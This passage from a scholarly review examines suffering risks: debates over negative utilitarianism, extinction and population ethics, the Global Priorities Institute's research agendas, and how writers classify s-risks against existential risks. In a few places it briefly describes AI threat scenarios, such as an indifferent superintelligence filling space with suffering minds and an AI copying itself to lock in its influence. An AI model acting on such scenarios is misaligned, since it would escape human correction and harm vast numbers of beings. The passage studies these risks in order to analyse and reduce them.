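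Magnus Vinding answered the extinction objection more fully in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*. He pointed out that LTNU only compares terrible lives with good ones, and doesn't cover other bad things such as murder, violated rights and frustrated wishes. Someone can therefore believe both that happiness never outweighs a tortured life and that killing everyone would be terrible. How extinction happens also matters, because humanity could end without any killing if everyone freely chose not to have children.

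This counts against violent extinction in the short run, but the expected number of future tortured lives soon outweighs it. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. If one in a million of them had a tortured life, there would be 10^22 tortured lives. Even if killing each of the eight billion people now alive were as bad as one tortured life, the tortured lives would outnumber the killings by more than a trillion to one. Vinding's appeal to the badness of death is weaker still because, as he says, everyone who is born also dies, so earlier extinction would probably mean fewer deaths overall.

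Vinding's empirical reply is better. He argues that nobody knows whether humanity will reduce suffering on balance, so LTNU alone doesn't settle whether human extinction would be good. Humanity might one day abolish suffering, reduce the number of wild animals, or prevent a crueller alien civilisation from taking its place. If sentient life died out and evolved again, hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering might follow. Given this uncertainty, a believer in LTNU could reasonably concentrate on making the future less miserable. But the reply depends on facts about the future, and if those facts were bad enough, LTNU would still favour a permanent end to sentient life.

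Vinding also doubted the intuition that extinction is bad, citing Metzinger's suggestion that evolution has given us an "existence bias" that makes us favour survival almost no matter what. But evolution also shaped our intuitions about pain, so the same argument applies to them and gives LTNU no advantage.

The extinction objection dates back at least to 1958, when R. N. Smart made it against classical negative utilitarianism, the view that we ought to minimise total suffering. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) calls it the most common argument against negative utilitarianism. Some philosophers have still accepted views of this kind. Knutsson quotes J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian" in 1963, and Clark Wolf, who proposed in 1996 that population choices should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation. Academic interest in giving suffering priority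 is thus decades older than the community that introduced the concept of suffering risk.

### The price of rejecting each principle

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability almost as compelling. Suppose we give up separability and judge worlds by their average welfare. Adding a child with a welfare level of 50 would then improve a world whose average is 10 but worsen a world whose average is 90. Whether to have a child would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Parfit thought absurd.

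Completeness is easier to give up, since some populations may be neither better nor worse than one another, nor exactly equal. But only the first half of the proof uses completeness, and without it a weaker form of LTNU still holds, in which there is some number of tortured lives that no number of happy lives can outweigh. If that number is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, and the expected future population is 10^28, the average person's chance of a tortured life would have to be below one in a billion billion to keep the expected number of tortured lives under ten billion.

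The weaker form comes closer to the idea of a suffering risk than LTNU does, because it considers both the severity of suffering and the number of lives affected. On this view, a future with ten billion tortured lives is definitely worse than an empty one. A future with a single tortured life might be neither better nor worse than an empty one, although Mogensen shows in a footnote that it could not be at least as good.

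Someone could instead accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. If each tortured life has a welfare level of −1,000 and each lousy life a level of −1, then ten billion tortured lives add up to −10 trillion, and 11 trillion lousy lives are worse, at −11 trillion. Anyone who simply adds up welfare has to accept this conclusion, and Mogensen says that his argument may be a reason to accept it. Doing so would also make it hard to see why the concept of a suffering risk should exclude mild suffering no matter how many beings feel it.

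One can also reject both the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and its contrary by saying that enough lousy lives are neither better nor worse than the tortured ones. This means giving up completeness. Another uncomfortable result is that if the future contains enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to vanish at once, even if everyone else would be blissfully happy.

The remaining option is to deny that bad lives can always outweigh good ones. Lexical total utilitarianism does this by giving each life two scores. The first covers what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. The theory compares populations by their total first scores and uses the second scores only to break ties.

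Suppose that ten excellent lives score (5, 0) each and a million lousy ones score (0, −1) each. The total is (50, −1,000,000), which counts as good because the first score is above zero. Now replace the lousy lives with one tortured life, which presumably also scores badly on what is deep and important, say (−40, −10). The total is (10, −10), which is still good. So on this theory excellent lives can compensate for a tortured one, and LTNU is false. Merely pleasant lives, at (0, 1) each, cannot, because their first scores always add up to zero. The value of a future with 10^35 happy people and 10^25 tortured ones therefore depends on whether the happy people's lives contain deep goods or only comfort.

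Mogensen thinks this option deserves more attention, partly because of animals. There are about 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens. A cod may produce a million young, and nearly all of them die before they can breed. Their brief lives may contain little except a painful death, but many may be barely conscious when they die, so he suggests their lives are perhaps only just not worth living.

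Mogensen says something similar of chickens raised for meat, of which American farms produced nearly nine billion in 2007. In one study of these birds shortly before slaughter, about 28 per cent had some pain from leg problems. Yet Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, two agricultural economists who studied the chickens' conditions, judged that their lives were worth living on average. Mogensen reports that many people find this very hard to believe, but he expects that the judgement is not far wrong, if it is wrong at all.

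If enough lousy lives can always outweigh good ones, there may already be enough of these animals to make the world bad on balance. Otherwise, the best human lives might outweigh any number of them. Mogensen qualifies this reassurance with "at least for now". His view of young animals also bears on the fear that settlers will spread wildlife through space. If most wild animals have lives that are only slightly bad, a galaxy full of them might not contain enough severe suffering to count as a suffering risk. It would if a small fraction died in agony and there were enough planets.

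Mogensen's paper does not mention suffering risks. It cites Tomasik only for an article on wild animals and Knutsson only on the extinction objection. It is therefore parallel to the literature on suffering risks, as is Crisp's essay, which does not mention the concept either. Even Vinding's comments on Mogensen do not use the term.

### Bliss, torture and pinpricks

Johan Gustafsson's *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022) argued against the moral views behind much of this work. Gustafsson conceded that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism have equally awkward counterparts for classical utilitarianism. Such objections can't help us choose between the two views, so he looked for one without a counterpart.

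His main example offers a choice between two outcomes for the same people. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture, and the rest have a century without pleasure or pain. If a century of torture is as bad as 100 million pinpricks, a negative utilitarian has to choose the second outcome once the population exceeds 100 million. Yet the first outcome seems better for everyone and more equal.

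In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, dated the next day, Vinding pointed out that the example defeats only views on which small pains can add up to outweigh torture. Someone who gives extreme suffering absolute priority over minor pain would choose the bliss and the pinpricks, as Gustafsson accepted.

Vinding then offered a counterpart for classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century. In the other, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. For a classical utilitarian, the 50-year periods cancel out, so the second outcome is better if enough people get the tiny pleasure to outweigh the one victim's torture. This implication looks at least as bad as any in Gustafsson's example.

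Gustafsson had discussed a simpler case of this kind in a footnote, where tiny pleasures offset tiny pains. He argued that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, most people who imagine them correctly will want both. Vinding objected that this assumes what classical utilitarians have to prove. He also cited an informal survey of 99 people, in which about 45 per cent would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The survey was small, but it shows that some people who are not philosophers also refuse such trades.

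Gustafsson's second example is a more damaging objection to people who do give severe pain absolute priority. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A view with a sharp threshold favours the century of pain, no matter how many people endure it.

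Vinding's first reply was that the threshold might lie between mild discomfort and genuine pain, so that the second outcome is only a century of discomfort. That outcome is then easier to accept, but the single pain in the first outcome need only be brief and slight to outweigh a century of bliss for everyone. This is close to Hurka's objection about the toothache in an ecstatic world, which people who care mainly about torture had hoped to avoid.

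His second reply was that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp line between them. Suppose there are a hundred pains, each slightly milder than the one before. If enough instances of each pain are always at least as bad as one instance of the pain before it, then enough instances of the mildest are at least as bad as one of the worst. Someone who denies both this conclusion and a sharp line has to say that some neighbouring pains can't be compared precisely, which means giving up completeness, at least in part. Mogensen's work suggests that this is acceptable, because a weaker form of LTNU survives without completeness.

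Gustafsson's second example, as stated, also does not work against Mogensen's own version of LTNU, because that version evaluates whole lives. Someone who has a century of bliss and then a short severe pain has had an excellent life overall.

Gustafsson's draft names Vinding and answers one of his suggestions in a footnote, which is evidence that philosophers had read, or at least heard from, the community that introduced suffering risks. But neither the abstract nor the passages that Vinding disputes mention suffering risks. Gustafsson was challenging a moral view that many people in that community hold, and his objections don't depend on concern about the far future.

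### Reasons to prevent miserable lives

Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024) defended a version of the person-affecting view that does not rank outcomes. On this view, the reasons for or against an act depend wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against it. A stranger you fail to rescue from drowning has a complaint. A happy person you never create has none, because that person doesn't exist, but a miserable person you do create has a strong one. This supports the Asymmetry about creating people as a rule for action, which says that we must not create miserable people just to add to the population and need not create happy ones.

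Pummer distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason makes it wrong not to act unless something outweighs it, while a permitting reason only helps to make an act permissible. On his view, the suffering in a possible life is a requiring reason against creating it, even if the life would be worth living overall, and the happiness is a permitting reason in favour. In his example, pressing a button creates Amy, who will have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering counts against pressing it, but her happiness is enough to make it permissible. Without permitting reasons, it would be wrong to have any child who would ever suffer.

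Pummer's view is partly a response to Parfit's non-identity problem. Climate policy, for example, affects when couples meet and conceive, so after two centuries it will have changed who exists. If we let the climate deteriorate, the people born then can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed under a better policy. Yet the better policy still seems required. Pummer answers that these people can still complain about the suffering in their lives, even if they are glad to be alive. If we could instead have created other people with as much happiness and less suffering, choosing the worse option is wrong, because it brings no extra happiness and so no permitting reason favours it.

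Much of this carries over to suffering risks. Suppose we could settle space carelessly, creating 10^35 happy people and 10^25 miserable ones, or carefully, creating 10^35 different people who are just as happy and nobody who is miserable. On Pummer's view, careless settlement would be wrong because the miserable people would have a complaint and there would be no extra happiness to set against it. Staying at home would be permissible as far as the unborn are concerned, since he sees no moral pressure to colonise space if all it does is increase total happiness.

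The verdict changes if careful settlement produces fewer happy people. If it produced only half as many, the careless option would add about five billion happy people for every miserable one. Pummer suspects that creating someone with 60 years of unbroken suffering could be permissible if it were a necessary side effect of creating billions of very happy people, but he denies that any number of marginally happy people could justify it. So his view may permit the kind of future that LTNU ranks below an empty universe. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, since Pummer takes no position on which outcomes are better and denies that we have to promote good outcomes as such.

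Pummer argues that a person's own happiness can partly or completely silence the reason their suffering gives against creating them. For example, if pressing a button would create Amy, whose happiness silences that reason, and also save an existing man from breaking his toe, you should press it. But other people's happiness cannot silence the complaint of someone whose life is miserable, even if it makes creating that person permissible. So a small benefit to people alive today would not make careless settlement a duty.

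Pummer's view also avoids a simple argument for extinction. On his view, the happiness of future people gives us no duty to prevent extinction, but existing people would have strong complaints against being killed. He thinks we face powerful moral pressure to tackle climate change and avoid various forms of civilisational collapse. He leaves open how to weigh duties to existing people against reasons about possible ones, and how to add up permitting reasons when the odds are tiny. These questions matter for suffering risks, many of which combine a small or unknown probability with an enormous number of victims.

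Despite the title of Pummer's paper, its text and footnotes never use the term "suffering risk" or cite the literature on it. Pummer cites Bostrom's 2013 article on existential risk among the works that treat future happiness as a strong reason to avoid extinction, and he thanks Crisp and Mogensen for written comments. His paper also developed in parallel with the suffering-risk literature, out of the debate that Parfit started.

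## What place did suffering risks have in global priorities research?

Mogensen worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at the University of Oxford in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It was the main academic institution for global priorities research, the study of how to do the most good with limited resources. The field draws mostly on philosophy and economics, and by 2024 the institute also had a psychology team.

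In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) explained why global priorities research needed an institute. Over about ten years, effective altruists had redirected a great deal of money and many careers and had produced plenty of new ideas, but academics had yet to examine many of them. Suffering risk was one such idea, since it came from effective altruism and was the subject of only a few journal articles. The institute's agendas list the questions its researchers wanted academics to work on and the writing they thought relevant, so they show how much of the idea of suffering risk had reached scholars who shared the movement's interests but did not work for either of the two centres behind the idea.

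### Is the future worth saving?

The 2020 agenda concentrates on a strong form of longtermism, which holds that the actions open to us today differ mainly in their effects on the very distant future. People often conclude from this that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. Greaves and colleagues pointed out that this conclusion depends on the assumption that humanity's continued existence has positive expected value. They wrote that on some scenarios and moral criteria, we should expect the future "to contain more bad than good". They wanted researchers to consider whether the value of the future is positive or negative, and how large it is, before comparing ways to prevent extinction.

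If the value of the future is negative, preventing extinction does harm, and improving the future is the better project. In Gottlieb's framework, the case for space settlement likewise depends on how much happiness and suffering one expects and how one weighs them. Greaves and colleagues added the question of the critical level, the level of welfare at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose that zero marks a life barely worth living, and that the future holds 10 billion lives at a level of 5. If the critical level is zero, these lives add 50 billion to the value of the world. If it is 10, each life counts as −5 and together they subtract 50 billion, even though every life is worth living.

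A future can be bad on balance without being a suffering risk, if nobody in it suffers severely. A future can also be good in expectation and carry a suffering risk that deserves priority. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 98 per cent chance of a future worth +100, a 1.9 per cent chance of one worth nothing, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a hellish one worth −10,000. Survival then has an expected value of +88. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the overall expected value by 8.8, while eliminating the risk of the hellish future would raise it by 9.

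Someone who prioritizes suffering risks for their own sake cares about that small chance whether or not the future is good on balance. The case depends on how bad the hellscape is. If it were worth −100 instead, preventing extinction would achieve about a hundred times as much as preventing the hellscape.

### Reasons to put the worst outcomes first

In the 2020 agenda, Greaves and colleagues asked, as a separate question, whether longtermists should be more concerned with avoiding the worst outcomes than with securing the best. One possible reason is that the worst outcomes are further below zero in value than the best are above it. The agenda's reading list includes Shulman's blog post on whether engineered pleasure and suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce. If they do, and if equal amounts of each matter equally, then the best and worst uses of a galaxy's energy are about equally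 far from zero, and this reason fails.

Another possible reason to work on suffering risks is that they are neglected. If a thousand people are working to prevent extinction and ten to prevent the worst futures, one more person might achieve more in the smaller group, because the easiest tasks there are still undone. This could be true even if extinction were the more important problem. But the tasks in a neglected field may also be few or hopeless, in which case it makes sense that few people work on them.

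The remaining reason is that the worst outcomes deserve more weight than the best ones. Suffering-focused ethics supports this on moral grounds, but risk aversion could also support it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) gives risk aversion as a possible ground for an asymmetry between the best and worst worlds, citing Richard Pettigrew's "Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?" in *The Monist*.

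Such a question could arise under a theory of risk by the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work they also cite. On her theory, you start from the worst outcome and add the gain from getting the better one, multiplied by an adjusted version of that outcome's probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 70 per cent chance counts as 49 per cent. In the following table, a good future is worth +100, a bad one −100 and extinction zero.

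| Chance of a good future | Chance of a bad future | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 30 per cent | +40 | −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2 |
| 80 per cent | 20 per cent | +60 | −100 + 0.64 × 200 = +28 |

In the first row, someone who goes by expected value wants humanity to survive, but the cautious person slightly prefers extinction, even though they agree about the facts and consider happiness and suffering equally important. Making a good future a little more likely changes the cautious person's mind, so they have a strong reason to work on the quality of the future. If extinction were the worst thing that could happen, the same caution would favour preventing it. Risk aversion can therefore support or undermine work to prevent extinction, depending on whether one takes outcomes worse than extinction seriously, as Sotala and Gloor asked people to do.

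It is doubtful whether altruists should be cautious in this way. An insurer can ignore the risk on a single policy because it holds thousands of others. In the same way, humanity's future may be one gamble among many if the universe contains a great deal of good and bad elsewhere. Philosophers at the institute asked whether this background risk means that people should in practice go by expected value.

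In their 2020 research agenda, Greaves and colleagues divided their reading lists into "academic literature" and "informal discussion". The only published academic work they cited on whether to prioritize preventing the worst outcomes was Thomas Hurka's article on asymmetries in value. They also cited a manuscript that MacAskill was still preparing, on extinction, asymmetry and option value. The informal list includes Althaus and Gloor's essay, a later piece by Gloor, and Tomasik's essay on astronomical future suffering. Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper is on neither list, perhaps because few philosophers read the Slovenian computing journal that published it. As a peer-reviewed article, it would have qualified as academic. The agenda's chapter on longtermism doesn't use the term "s-risk".

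### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want to prevent extinction, because extinction is irreversible. If humanity survives, later generations may know more and can then decide what to do. Greaves and colleagues asked whether this "option value" is a strong reason to prevent extinction, and how likely future decision-makers are to use their power in ways we would be happy with.

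Suppose there is an even chance of a future worth +100 and one worth −120. The expected value is −10, so extinction looks slightly better. But suppose people in some of the bad futures recognise the problem and bring the value up to zero. The expected value becomes positive if this happens in more than a sixth of the bad futures, and rises to +20 if it happens in half of them.

This argument is least convincing for suffering risks. Many of the scenarios involve a cruel regime, an indifferent civilisation or an AI system with the wrong goals, and the people or machines in charge wouldn't try to correct anything. The institute's philosophers were interested in how AI might cause "lock-in", where some features of society last for an extremely long time. An AI system could copy itself to new hardware indefinitely and keep shaping the world in the same way. A future of extreme suffering that was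 locked in this way would have no option value. Even if a later generation did put things right, it couldn't undo past suffering, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that happiness cannot make up for it.

The 2020 agenda also includes a more cautious version of the idea, the "long reflection". Humanity would spend a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, working out what is ultimately valuable before making any irreversible decision of great importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. This resembles Torres's and Peppiatt's calls for delay, but it rests on doubt about our present values rather than on predictions about war or wildlife. Every powerful group would have to wait, because any one of them could settle space during the reflection and take the choice away from the others.

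### Large-scale suffering in the 2024 agendas

In November 2024 the institute published a separate agenda for each of its subjects. The philosophers dropped the heading "the longtermism paradigm", which they had come to find confusing, and stressed that they were not collectively advocating any view. In their agenda they ask whether we should prioritise "the reduction of large-scale future suffering and other forms of harm". They also ask how efforts to prevent futures with "enormous amounts of suffering" compare with work on extinction, and whether one is typically far better than the other.

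This is close to asking whether suffering risks should be a priority, though the term does not appear in the body of the agenda. The wording is also broader than the 2017 definition, because it sets no threshold and covers "other forms of extreme disvalue" besides suffering.

The question comes under "trajectory changes", meaning improvements to the future on the assumption that humanity survives. The category also includes economic growth, institutional reform, the values of future generations and saving money for later. But in one of the 2017 paper's main scenarios, an indifferent superintelligence fills space with suffering minds, and it might wipe out humanity first. Preventing that outcome is not a trajectory change, because humanity doesn't survive in it. It does prevent extinction, but the extinction is the smaller part of the disaster. Researchers who choose between preventing extinction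 and improving the future of surviving humans can easily miss such cases.

The agenda's section on digital minds partly fills the gap. The philosophers argue that there is no reason to expect people to treat future AI systems that matter morally any better than we now treat personal computers or characters in video games. If such systems become very numerous and people mistreat even a small share of them, the abuse will be enormous. Althaus and Gloor made essentially the same argument with their 10^25 unhappy beings, and Sotala and Gloor made a similar point about wounded game characters. The philosophers say that these risks are not widely recognised and ask how to reduce them.

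Here they cite Sotala and Gloor's paper, along with Tomasik's 2017 report for the Foundational Research Institute on AI and future suffering. Four years earlier, the paper had been missing from the reading on outcomes worse than extinction. But this is only a mention, since they list the paper among six works after the question, and the question does not depend on it.

Elsewhere the philosophers cite the community's writing for narrower points. On future suffering in general, the only work of Tomasik's they cite is an article on wild animals. They cite it again when they observe that claims that most animals have lives not worth living often rest on "intuitive conjectures". On decision theory, they cite Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 work, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, about cooperating with distant agents whom one cannot affect.

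Sotala and Gloor proposed more research on which physical or computational processes produce suffering. The institute's philosophers, citing Althaus and Baumann on malevolent people who gain power, asked whether accurate information about the physical basis of sentience could be dangerous, because such a person might use it on a large scale. Someone who knows how to build a mind that cannot suffer probably also knows a good deal about how to build one that can. The same research could prevent accidental suffering and help a sadist or an extortionist, so its value depends on which danger is greater and on who learns the results.

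The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) is closer to the approach of 2020. The agenda treats it as crucial whether the future will contain much more happiness or much more suffering, since the answer may determine whether altruists should improve the future's quality or prevent extinction. It defines improving quality as "reducing suffering and improving happiness", which combines two aims that people worried about suffering risks would separate. Making a billion contented people slightly happier would count as improving quality but would do nothing to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

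The psychologists also want to study the n-rate, the ratio at which people trade suffering against happiness, as a fact about human psychology. They ask whether it changes with the framing, and whether people answer differently when they think about the actions needed to bring an outcome about. If people's ratios vary widely with the wording of the question, a philosopher who relies on his own sense that 10 or 100 is about right should be less confident in it.

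The psychologists ask how to identify malevolent leaders and limit the harm they do, which is the subject of Althaus and Baumann's report, but they don't cite the report or use the term "s-risk" in any of their research questions. The clearest personal link with the community is a 2021 paper on population ethics in *Cognition*, which is on their reading list. Althaus, who helped develop the concept of suffering risk, wrote it with Mogensen, one of the institute's philosophers, and two psychologists, Lucius Caviola and Geoffrey Goodwin.

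### Unjust futures

Suffering is only one way a long future could be terrible. In a stable society, a tenth of the population could own the rest as slaves, but feed them well and use drugs to keep them mildly content. There would be little severe suffering, so this would not be a suffering risk, and total welfare might even be positive. Many people would still consider it a catastrophe if it lasted a million years.

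One question in the philosophy agenda is whether possible future justice or injustice should affect how we evaluate human extinction. The sources it cites on this include Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Barrett and David Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press. The chapter is about institutional longtermism, the view that very long-term considerations should at least partly determine which institutions we set up and keep. The philosophers at the institute also wanted to know whether legitimacy, justice and democracy support or count against this view.

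The global priorities research agenda asks whether we should welcome or oppose a stable world government, and how to avoid one forming in bad conditions. These questions matter for suffering risks because many proposals for reducing them require powerful institutions. Torres wanted an authority strong enough to prevent war, and Sotala and Gloor thought that a singleton with humane values could stop almost any disaster. Yet a permanent world government that turned cruel would be one of the worst outcomes imaginable, and nobody outside it could intervene. Someone who cares only about suffering would weigh the suffering such a government would prevent against the suffering it might cause. Those who also care about justice could object even to a government that kept its subjects comfortable, if it gave them no say.

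The philosophers also cite chapters of *Essays on Longtermism* on AI systems that seek power, government spending to prevent catastrophes, infinite worlds, and reasons to care less about people in the far future, but not in connection with large-scale suffering.

### After the institute closed

The institute closed eight or nine months after the first versions of both 2024 agendas came out. The philosophers had described AI as a new focus and expected that part of their agenda to grow. The closure also ended the institute's publication of working papers, which had included the first circulated versions of Mogensen's derivation of LTNU and Greaves's survey of existential catastrophe.

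MacAskill, who contributed to the institute's 2020 agenda, returned to one of its questions in 2026, after the institute had closed. He and Assadi criticized maxipok's sharp division between very good and nearly worthless futures. If the value of the future varies by degree, improving it can matter as much as preserving it. The division also fits suffering risks poorly, because it values failed futures at close to zero, and a future full of suffering would be worth far less than zero.

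## How do writers on catastrophic risk define and classify suffering risks?

Maxipok divides futures into existential catastrophes and everything else, so anyone who follows it has to decide where suffering risks belong. Some writers count them as the worst class of existential risk, some treat the two categories as overlapping, and others list suffering risks separately under their own letter. The choice matters most for a future that is good on balance but contains vast suffering.

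### One mixed future, classified three ways

In 2017, Daniel called suffering risks the worst existential risks. Two later works on AI also classify them as existential risks, without the exceptions he added in 2019. Alexey Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, calls them "a form of existential risks". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review from the French Center for AI Safety, call them a "special class of existential risks".

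Daniel's universe, three quarters happy and one quarter in agony, is hard to classify under this scheme. If every suffering catastrophe is also an existential one, this universe must be both or neither. If it is both, humanity has lost its potential in a mostly happy universe, and a follower of maxipok has no reason to prefer that universe to extinction. If it is neither, the category of suffering catastrophes excludes agony across a quarter of the universe, which the 2017 definition clearly covers.

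Althaus and Gloor held that suffering risks and existential risks overlap, but neither category includes the other. On this view, a universe with vast suffering is a suffering catastrophe regardless of one's moral views, but whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on them. A drawback is that two people who agree on every forecast may give different estimates of existential risk.

Grey and Segerie also list "ikigai risks", or i-risks, alongside suffering risks, citing Roman Yampolskiy. *Ikigai* is Japanese for a life's purpose. An i-risk is the danger that people will be safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose, because machines do everything meaningful better than they can. With lettered categories like these, writers can classify the universe Daniel describes as an s-risk without first settling on a moral theory.

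| Future | Worst class of existential risk | Overlapping categories | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly | Existential | Existential | X |
| Nearly everyone lives in agony | Both | Both | S |
| Mostly happy, with vast suffering | Both or neither | Suffering, and existential on some moral views | S |

A single AI system could cause both extinction and a suffering catastrophe, although the separate labels "x-risk" and "s-risk" suggest that the two exclude one another. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the chance of a suffering catastrophe is 2 per cent, and half of the suffering catastrophes follow extinction. The chance of at least one disaster is then 11 per cent, not the 12 per cent obtained by adding the two probabilities.

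Whether suffering risks count as existential risks also affects how to read published estimates. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. If suffering risks are a class of existential risk, that figure already includes them. If the categories only overlap, it omits every suffering catastrophe that leaves humanity's potential intact, and the total danger from AI is higher than one in ten. The omission may be small, since the Center on Long-Term Risk writes in its *Beginner's guide* that the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction. That is a lower estimate than the "comparable" probability in Sotala and Gloor's abstract.

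### Extinction as the unit of badness

Greaves worked with a broad idea of existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth, or worse. She found a definition limited to extinction too narrow because it omits a nuclear war that leaves a few survivors at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime that permanently keeps most people in very poor conditions.

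The words "or worse" cover a global hellscape. Whether they also cover a mixed future depends on the n-rate, the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. Suppose the future holds 100 units of happiness, and some event would add one unit of suffering. At an n-rate of 1, the event destroys 1 per cent of the future's value and is not an existential catastrophe. At 80, it destroys 80 per cent and probably is one. At 150, it is worse than extinction, because the future's value falls from +100 to −50.

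The definition fails for people who expect the future to be bad even without a catastrophe. If someone values that future at −10, extinction is an improvement of 10, so almost any misfortune, however minor, is "worse than extinction" and counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledged that her benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She noted that someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering might deny this, and left open what benchmark such a person should use. The definition of a suffering risk avoids this problem because it compares future suffering with past suffering and assumes nothing about the value of survival.

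In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to the reliance on value for a different reason. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk and defines such risk by the loss of very large quantities of value. The approach rests on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions, and on transhumanism, the hope that technology will take people beyond present human limits. They say that most people do not share these values. Their criticism mostly does not apply to the definition of suffering risk, since people can think vast agony would be terrible without hoping for a transhuman future. But anyone who classifies suffering risks as a kind of existential risk has to say what humanity's potential is, and so takes on the assumptions that Cremer and Kemp dispute.

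### Where taxonomies put suffering

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter by Grey and Segerie in a textbook on AI safety, sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and by severity into individual or local, catastrophic and existential. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and an existential risk as one that permanently keeps civilisation from the technological, moral or cultural heights it might otherwise reach.

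Grey and Segerie discuss suffering risks after these categories, in a box marked as an optional note. They cite Althaus and Gloor's essay, an introduction by Baumann and the *Beginner's guide*, all from the originating community, but not the peer-reviewed paper of 2017. They also compare future suffering with all the suffering in human history instead of all the suffering on Earth. This leaves out hundreds of millions of years of animal pain and makes the threshold for a suffering risk much easier to reach. One of their examples still falls short of it. They imagine researchers whose simulations of evolution accidentally create "millions of suffering beings", but the suffering of those beings would take an extremely long time to exceed what billions of humans have already endured.

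Their classification of mixed futures depends on the word "moral" in their account of existential risk. A rich civilisation that keeps trillions of artificial minds in miserable servitude may be as technologically advanced as possible but has arguably failed morally, and on that reading its suffering counts as an existential catastrophe. This is the best defence of the subclass view, though it would also count any permanent injustice grave enough to disgrace a civilisation as an existential catastrophe.

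Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, classified whole futures instead of risks. They distinguished four paths:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events cause it significant harm;
- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical technology sets it on a different course;
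- astronomical trajectories, in which it expands beyond Earth.

They thought the status quo unlikely to last into the distant future, and several paths of the other kinds possible.

The types describe what happens to civilisation but not how its inhabitants fare. Both Daniel's universe and one in which everybody is happy are astronomical trajectories. A civilisation could also undergo a technological transformation and fill its computers with miserable minds without leaving the solar system. Someone worried about suffering would therefore have to subdivide each type. Baum and colleagues said that whether people should try to change the trajectory depends on empirical and ethical factors, and that trying to do so may be especially important under some ethical frameworks.

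They were familiar with the idea of a suffering risk. The article grew out of a discussion that Baum led at a workshop in Sweden on 9 September 2017, nine days after *Informatica* received Sotala and Gloor's manuscript. Its fourteen authors include Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, as well as Torres, Turchin and Yampolskiy.

### Climate, extinction and cryonics

One definition of existential risk from climate research leaves little room for outcomes worse than extinction. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) define existential risks as those that threaten the existence of a subject, which may be a person, a community, a state or all of humanity. These risks may threaten survival or, less severely, basic human needs. The researchers place well-being at a third level, which they say existential risk commonly excludes.

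On this scale nothing ranks above the loss of survival, so suffering can only be a lesser harm than death. The definition also covers only humans, which leaves out wild animals and artificial minds. It suits the purpose of Huggel and colleagues, who want to describe what rising seas may do to an island community that has nowhere else to go. Such a community can face an existential risk in their sense while humanity as a whole is safe. A suffering risk, by contrast, has to be astronomical in scale and need not threaten anybody's survival.

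ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, start from Bostrom's definition, which they say covers irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as well as extinction. They set these other outcomes aside because they ask only what could kill everyone and how likely it is. That limit is reasonable for a review, but it leaves out suffering that could come from the same dangers. They mention the Aum Shinrikyo cult as a near-apocalyptic group that tried to make weapons from anthrax, whereas Sotala and Gloor (2017) mention its torture of defectors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also describe an AI system that wipes out humanity through indifference, but their account stops at extinction, while in Sotala and Gloor's paper the worst part may be what the system builds afterwards.

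Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the 2,778 AI researchers in one survey gave at least a 10 per cent probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Respondents could have counted a hellscape as an equally bad outcome, but the answers don't show how many did.

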